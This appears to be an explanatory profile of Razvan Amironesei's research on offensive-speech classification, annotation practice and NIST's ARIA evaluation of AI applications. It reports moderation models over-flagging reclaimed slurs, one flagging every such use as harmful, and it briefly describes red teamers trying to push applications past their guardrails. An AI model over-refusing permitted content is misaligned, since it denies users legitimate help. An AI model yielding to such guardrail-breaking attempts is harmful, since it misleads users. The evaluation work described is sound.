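In *Relationality and Offensive Speech* (2023), Amironesei and Díaz turned the argument into a research agenda. They rejected classifiers that rely on "common sense" or common decency, because such standards tend to reflect the norms of dominant groups. African American English has its own grammar, but annotators often treat it as bad or rude English. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on annotators' labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Annotators were less likely to rate such tweets offensive when the researchers told them about the dialect or asked them to consider the writer's likely race. Amironesei and Díaz pointed out that nobody knows why. The annotators may have understood the tweets better or feared looking racist.

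They mainly proposed inferring social relations from writing style. Osama Khalid and Padmini Srinivasan had shown in 2020 that people's writing style, apart from their topic, can predict which online community they belong to. If two people write in a similar style, they may share norms, and a slur between them is more likely to be friendly. Amironesei and Díaz also suggested looking beyond the text, for example at whether two users have liked each other's posts before or whether one later blocks the other.

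They called their account "socio-ethical". The social side is familiar to linguists, who have long studied how groups mark themselves by their speech. The ethical side comes from Foucault's late work on how people shape their own lives, on which Amironesei had published an article in French in 2014. On this view, people who adopt a way of speaking are also deciding who to be and how to relate to others. The paper doesn't settle how to measure this, and developers could use most of its proposals in a classifier without the ethical side.

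Both papers are conceptual and report no classifier experiment. They make a good case that existing systems misread some speech, but they don't show that adding social information would fix it.

### Context, privacy and hate

The most obvious objection to the relational view is that a classifier seldom has the information it requires. Many people post anonymously, and strangers may read a message that its writer meant for friends. Díaz and colleagues conceded that identifying everyone's social position may be impossible, and recommended also letting users say what they find offensive. Amironesei and Díaz added that people can fake a style to mock a group or win its trust. For example, a harasser who learns to write like a drag queen could exploit any exception made for drag queens.

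Inferring identity may not even help much. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether a writer belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and combined it with a second model to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. The combination did about as well as a strong model without the identity prediction. This is only one attempt, and it is cruder than what Amironesei and Díaz had in mind, because it predicts a person's group but leaves out the relation between two people.

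Privacy is a more serious objection because it grows stronger as the technology improves. A platform that could reliably tell which users are gay could spare their jokes from deletion, but a hostile government could demand the same data. Both papers acknowledge the danger. Amironesei and Díaz cite research on transgender people's fears of software that guesses gender, which can misgender them and take away their say in how they are classified. They rightly describe this as an unresolved tension, since the people the relational view should protect are often those with the most to lose from being identified.

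Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) raised a different problem in *Subjective Isms?*, though they did not direct it at Amironesei's papers. They argued that researchers should distinguish hate from offence, which is a personal reaction that people can reasonably differ about. In their view, whether a statement is sexist or racist depends on whether it contains a stereotype that a culture holds about a group, so an annotator who fails to see the sexism in "women need to be protected" is mistaken. Researchers who treat every reaction as equally valid cannot call that a mistake.

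Amironesei and Díaz can answer part of this, because they too distinguish offensive speech from hate speech, and a social relation is more than one person's feeling. They also say in their 2022 paper that an antisemitic private message can do harm even if it offends nobody who reads it. But the two approaches still lead to different conclusions about some jokes. Drag queens' insults, for example, often play on stereotypes about femininity and sex. If the presence of a stereotype makes a statement hateful, these jokes are hateful whoever tells them, and a platform that permitted them would be permitting hateful statements. On the relational view, the relation between the speakers can change what the joke means. The relational view better describes how friends talk, but the stereotype test is much easier to apply to a text from an unknown writer.

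### Who labels the data

Both views make it important to know who annotates the data. The ImageNet article had criticised that dataset's creators for recording almost nothing about their annotators. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, offered a practical remedy, a set of 25 questions for dataset makers to answer in writing. Amironesei was one of the seven authors, along with Denton. The questions cover five stages of the work:

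| Stage | Some of the questions |
|--|--|
| Formulating the task | Which parts of it are subjective? What exact instructions did annotators receive? |
| Selecting annotators | Whose perspectives should count for more? Do the annotators include people whom a resulting model may affect? |
| Choosing a platform | How much did annotators earn? How could they communicate with the dataset's makers? |
| Analysing the labels | Where did annotators disagree? How do their individual answers relate to the final labels? |
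| Releasing and maintaining the dataset | Could the labels go out of date? Can annotators withdraw their data? |

The questions about pay are there because working conditions are bad. Díaz and colleagues cite studies that put the median wage at about $2 an hour and found that only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum of $7.25. For every hour of paid work, workers also spent about 18 unpaid minutes, partly looking for tasks. The questions about disagreement are there because labels are often settled by majority vote, as ImageNet's team did, and this can erase the views of a minority who understand the material best.

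For example, a team might recruit annotators who have experienced online harassment to label 20,000 tweets for toxicity. It might first test them on a few tweets that it considers clearly toxic, and reject anyone who doesn't label those tweets as toxic. The form would require the team to disclose this test so that others could object to it. They would have good reason to object, because the test assumes that the team can recognise toxicity in a tweet without context. Díaz and Amironesei disputed that assumption in their workshop paper the following month.

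Annotators chosen by identity can still disagree widely. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge 300 posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. The annotators agreed very little on whether and how a slur was reclaimed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from 0.05 to 0.18. Two people read the same tweet about a "lemonade moment" differently because only one took it as a reference to Beyoncé.

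Díaz and Amironesei had written that no social group is monolithic, but these results are a bigger problem for their proposal than that remark suggests. If members of a group disagree this much, adding more of them will not produce a single correct label. The study was small and its participants came through networks of AI researchers, so a wider sample might show even more disagreement.

Chance and colleagues found good evidence that the writer's identity matters. They asked annotators whether they would report each post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and again if the author did not. They then averaged the gap between each post's Perspective score and the share of annotators who would report it. For posts with the n-word, the gap was 0.14 when annotators imagined an outsider as the author and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. In effect, Perspective scored these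 posts as if outsiders had written them. For the b-word, which people of all kinds now use, the gap was slightly smaller when annotators imagined an insider.

### Language models and reclaimed slurs

Platforms are now replacing classifiers like Perspective with large language models, which can follow a written policy. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such systems, four general-purpose and four built for moderation, on the same 300 posts. Agreement with the annotators' majority vote ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance. Agreement was lowest for the n-word. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers had designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

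Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. This improved the results of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems, but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, mainly because it became more lenient about everything, including some real abuse. The models that explained their answers began to repeat words from the definitions, even when their answers were wrong.

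The results warrant some caution because the annotators often disagreed and the general-purpose models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may detect more hints in the wording, but no model can identify who wrote a post if nothing in the post reveals it.

Models have done much better in experiments that supply this information. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2025), the sociologist Thomas Davidson showed models a hate speech policy and simulated posts that varied in the slur used and the user's demographics, then compared the models' decisions with those of 1,854 people. The larger models came close to human judgment but still showed biases. An earlier version, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that GPT-4o recognised the norms that let marginalised groups use reclaimed slurs.

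GPT-4o was also among the models that did poorly with text alone. The two tests differ in other ways, since Davidson's posts were artificial and Chance and Chang's judges came from the communities concerned. Even so, together they are the best evidence so far for the relational view, because the same model did far better when it was given information about the speaker. A platform would have to give the model that information about real people, which makes the privacy problem harder to avoid. Chance and Chang instead recommend sending such cases to human reviewers and giving the communities concerned a say in the policy.

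## Testing AI applications at NIST, 2024 to 2026

Amironesei is now a social scientist at NIST, the US government's laboratory for measurement and standards. According to NIST's *Human-Centered Technologies Group Staff* page, last updated in April 2026, he leads work on standards for documenting AI. This work is part of Zero Drafts, a pilot project in which NIST writes early versions of AI standards for standards bodies to develop. He also leads data annotation for ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a research programme that tests AI applications partly by watching people use them.

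The date he joined is less clear. His NIST profile page, *Razvan Amironesei (Fed)* (2023), dates from May 2023, but a paper published that July lists him as unaffiliated. By August 2024 he had co-written ARIA's evaluation plan with ten others.

A slide in NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* lists Amironesei as annotation lead, alongside Jonathan Fiscus for model testing, Theodore Jensen for field testing and Craig Greenberg for scoring. Reva Schwartz, a NIST research scientist, led ARIA in 2024.

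### Why accuracy scores were not enough

An AI application can do its job well and still hurt someone, depending on whether people read its answers, believe them and act on them, and what happens when they do. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that benchmarks record none of this. Benchmark scores can also be too high because a model saw the test questions in training.

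The ARIA team compared evaluating chatbots with assessing bank loans. A lender estimates the probability that borrowers will default, and later finds out how many did and how much money it lost. Someone who gives a chatbot a "hallucination" score of 1.5% has no such record of how often its false statements misled people or what harm they did. The comparison is good, but it sets a high standard for ARIA because lenders check their estimates against very large numbers of real loans.

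NIST (2024) said the programme partly fulfilled an assignment in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Developers choose whether to submit an application. NIST does not use the results for oversight or certification.

### Three scenarios, three kinds of test

Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, set out three harmless scenarios to stand in for more serious risks:

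| Scenario | What the application had to do | Risk it stood for |
|--|--|--|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that suits a person's diet, allergies and preferences | Worse results for some groups of people than for others |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel information | False statements made with confidence |

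Each scenario has guardrails, which specify what the application may and may not tell the user. An application violates them if it releases prohibited content, such as the ending of *Friends*, or withholds permitted content, for example by refusing to discuss the show at all.

Every application went through three kinds of test. In model testing, a script sends fixed prompts to check that the application does what its developer claims. The Meal Planner prompts were requests for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs, then for versions suitable for a vegetarian, someone with nut allergies and someone who likes them "the more raw, the better".

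In red teaming, people try to make an application violate its guardrails, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people use the application as they normally would, to plan their own trips or meals. The pilot's field testers were federal government volunteers. Testers in both groups filled in a questionnaire after each scenario and did not know which company's application they were using.

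### What annotators do

Annotators then read the conversations, after learning the scenarios and criteria and passing a required test. For each conversation, they first assess risk by deciding whether the application violated a guardrail. They receive reference material for this because they need to know the plot to recognise a spoiler.

If annotators find a violation, they answer four more sets of questions. These cover whether the replies were relevant and informative, how the user and the application responded to each other, whether the application seemed confident or persuasive, and whether the conversation was useful. Otherwise, they answer only the questions about usefulness. Some answers are yes or no, and others are ratings from 1 to 10.

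Two of the rules address problems that Amironesei and his co-authors had criticised in earlier datasets. Annotators who disagree discuss the case. If they still disagree, NIST keeps their separate answers, whereas ImageNet's team took a majority vote. NIST also planned to document how it recruited annotators and how diverse they were.

Under the design document, annotators must also make their judgments "free from interpretation" and must not guess what users intended. This rule is harder to reconcile with Amironesei's earlier work. In his workshop slides, *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, he wrote that the programme treats text as discourse and tries to account for annotators' subjectivity. Annotators can hardly decide whether a reply is persuasive without interpreting it. The questionnaires help somewhat, because they record how the conversation seemed to the participant. His papers on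 offensive speech had criticised toxicity ratings for lacking this information.

In *ARIA Community Building*, NIST invited outside experts to join a steering group on annotation design, with Amironesei and Noah Schulman as its NIST leads.

### The measurement tree

NIST combines all these answers in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which is a measurement tree. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines measurement trees mathematically. Amironesei was one of its five authors.

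The leaves of the tree are individual answers. Each node above them summarises the nodes directly below it, using a rule the designers choose. Suppose the designers group four answers into the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2). Taking the mean gives 2 for each pair and 2 at the top of the tree. Taking the maximum gives 3 and 2 for the pairs, and 3 at the top.

The pilot tree measured only the risk that an application is not valid and reliable, meaning that it does not do what its users need or does not do it consistently. The team converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. For each of the three kinds of test, it summarised the answers to each question and combined the summaries into one score for annotators and one for testers. It then took the mean of the two scores for each kind of test and used the worst of the three means as the overall score.

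In the pilot report, NIST (2025) printed the figures for Application A, a travel planner:

- Model testing: 0.72, from annotators only
- Red teaming: (3.52 from annotators + 2.24 from testers) ÷ 2 = 2.88
- Field testing: (3.06 from annotators + 1.67 from testers) ÷ 2 ≈ 2.36
- Overall: max(0.72, 2.88, 2.36) = 2.88

A reader can trace the 2.88 down the tree to red teaming, where annotators gave the worst marks for unnatural dialogue (4.98) and low-value information (4.69). Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, told GovCIO Media & Research for its article *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough for systems this complex.

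Trees are harder to rank than single scores. Greenberg and colleagues proved that trees with the same shape and the same rules have a partial order, provided that the values at each node can be ordered. If M and N are two such trees, with values Mₖ and Nₖ at node k, then M ≤ N if and only if Mₖ ≤ Nₖ at every node k. If M is better at one node and worse at another, neither tree ranks above the other. This restriction is sensible because it prevents a high score for politeness from offsetting a dangerous fault, but in practice it would leave many pairs of applications unranked.

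### The pilot and its results

In November 2025, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations had submitted seven applications. NIST (2025) identified them in a slide presentation as OpenAI, Cohere, RAND, Krish and CSA. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations.

NIST published detailed results for three applications without naming their developers. Greenberg and colleagues analysed the same three applications, drawing on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions.

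| | A: travel | B: television | C: meals |
|--|--|--|--|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Greenberg and colleagues used the trees only to describe each application, because the applications did different tasks and the team had not yet worked out how uncertain the scores were. The scores therefore do not show that A is better than C.

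C's score shows why Greenberg and colleagues were cautious. It comes entirely from model testing, which used only eight prompts for the Meal Planner script, whereas the people who used C to plan meals rated it well, at 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledged that these high marks came from small samples. They suggested that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that C may do badly with isolated prompts, or that the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. A benchmark alone would not have revealed this disagreement, though the pilot's results do not establish which explanation is right.

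B's results contain a similar gap. The field testers' score for having seen spoilers was 0.0, the best possible, while annotators who read field-test conversations gave B 3.26 for guardrail violations. People who haven't watched a series can't always tell that they have just read a spoiler. Annotators also counted permitted information that the application withheld, which a user might never notice. One of ARIA's original aims was to compare what happened with what users noticed, and neither group's scores alone would have shown this gap.

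### How far the scores depend on judgment

Annotators often found it hard to say whether an application had violated a guardrail. Of their 741 answers to that question, 185 were yes, 445 were no and 111 were "unable to determine". The report also lists 49 yes and 218 no answers after calibration, the stage at which annotators discuss difficult cases. Yes answers thus made up 29% of definite answers before calibration and 18% after it, although the two sets may not cover the same conversations.

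Some scores may reflect the annotation more than the applications. All three applications scored exactly 4.69 for low-value information in red teaming, and they scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. A travel planner, a television guide and a meal planner would be very unlikely to give equal amounts of unnecessary information. Only two annotators worked on this category, and they made 65 annotations in the whole pilot, so their habits could explain the match, as could the way the team converted answers to the scale. Greenberg and colleagues listed superfluous content among the risks that recurred across the applications, but these figures are weak evidence for that.

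The order of the questions may also distort the scores. If the pilot followed the design document, annotators rated the quality of replies only in conversations where they had already found a violation. The tree then averaged these ratings with answers about all the conversations, which probably made the applications look worse than they were.

The weights in the tree matter less than the choice of rule for combining answers. The design document gives all answers equal weight by default. Counting annotators twice as heavily as testers would raise A's overall score from 2.88 to 3.09, lower B's from 4.29 to about 4.05 and leave C's unchanged. But the team combined field testers' answers about B, which were 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.0, by taking the median, 5.00. With the mean, 3.33, B's overall score would fall to 3.55, and its worst result would come from red teaming instead of field testing.

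Averaging can also hide a fault. In model testing, A scored 3.00 for guardrail violations but close to zero on the other four questions, so its overall score was only 0.72. Schwartz and colleagues had wanted the tree to stop strengths in one area from concealing weaknesses in another. The tree does still show the 3.00, which is an advantage over an ordinary benchmark score, but only for people who look below the tree's overall score.

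It is also doubtful that the pilot measured risk. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences are. Field testers gave B marks of 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, and 5.00 corresponds to the middle of a seven-point scale. These middling ratings of a television guide helped produce what Greenberg and colleagues called a potentially "moderate" risk. The tree gives no more weight to a recipe that could kill someone with an allergy than to one that costs too much. The pilot report's abstract more accurately describes the trees as a way to measure validity.

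The scenarios raise the same doubt. Developers train models specifically to withhold instructions for making weapons, so an application that gives away the end of *Friends* may still withhold dangerous information, and the reverse is also possible. Schwartz and colleagues said that NIST would check in each evaluation whether the scenarios approximate the real risks. One convincing way to check would be to test the same applications on both kinds of information and see whether the results agree.

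The pilot showed that NIST could run all three kinds of test on outside companies' applications and combine the results in a form that others can inspect and recalculate. Its results can't be used to estimate how often any of these applications would harm the public, because nineteen field testers are too few and federal volunteers may not use chatbots the way other people do.

### From pilot to planning manual

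The evaluation plan called for a first full evaluation in spring 2025 and, once ARIA was fully operational, hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. The pilot report proposed changes to the method. In the pilot, the team decided which questions counted towards validity only after testing, so the data could have influenced the choice. NIST said it could instead decide this while designing an evaluation, and it intended to write matching annotation and questionnaire items. It also planned to measure uncertainty and to explore giving some questions more weight than others. Its 2025 presentation added scenarios for particular industries, starting with finance.

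On 18 September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, by Jensen, Przybocki, Amironesei and four others. According to NIST's *Search Publications by* page for Amironesei, it outlines the components needed to evaluate an AI application in the ARIA way. The manual is a guide to planning such an evaluation, unlike the pilot report, which described what NIST had done. NIST had suggested in 2024 that a consortium of outside organisations might eventually run ARIA-style evaluations on a larger scale. The page gives a total of three publications by Amironesei. Two are the manual and the pilot report, and the third may be *Branching Out*.

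### Public talks

Amironesei spoke about annotation at the first ARIA workshop, which NIST held in Washington on 12 November 2024. NIST's *ARIA Workshop #1* lists a twenty-minute talk by him, before an exercise in which participants suggested examples of good answers for annotators to consult. A 2025 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, included an invited talk with a similar title, *The Role of Annotation and Dataset Documentation in the ARIA Program*, but the conference page does not name the speaker.

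The Washington slides are about method. One contains only the heading "Decontextualized 'Safety'". The quotation marks may express doubt about calling a system safe without considering who uses it and how, but the slide does not include what Amironesei said about it. He appears to have made no public statement of his own on AI safety as a whole, on catastrophic risk or on how governments should regulate AI. The ARIA documents are collective work, so they cannot be taken as a statement of his own views.
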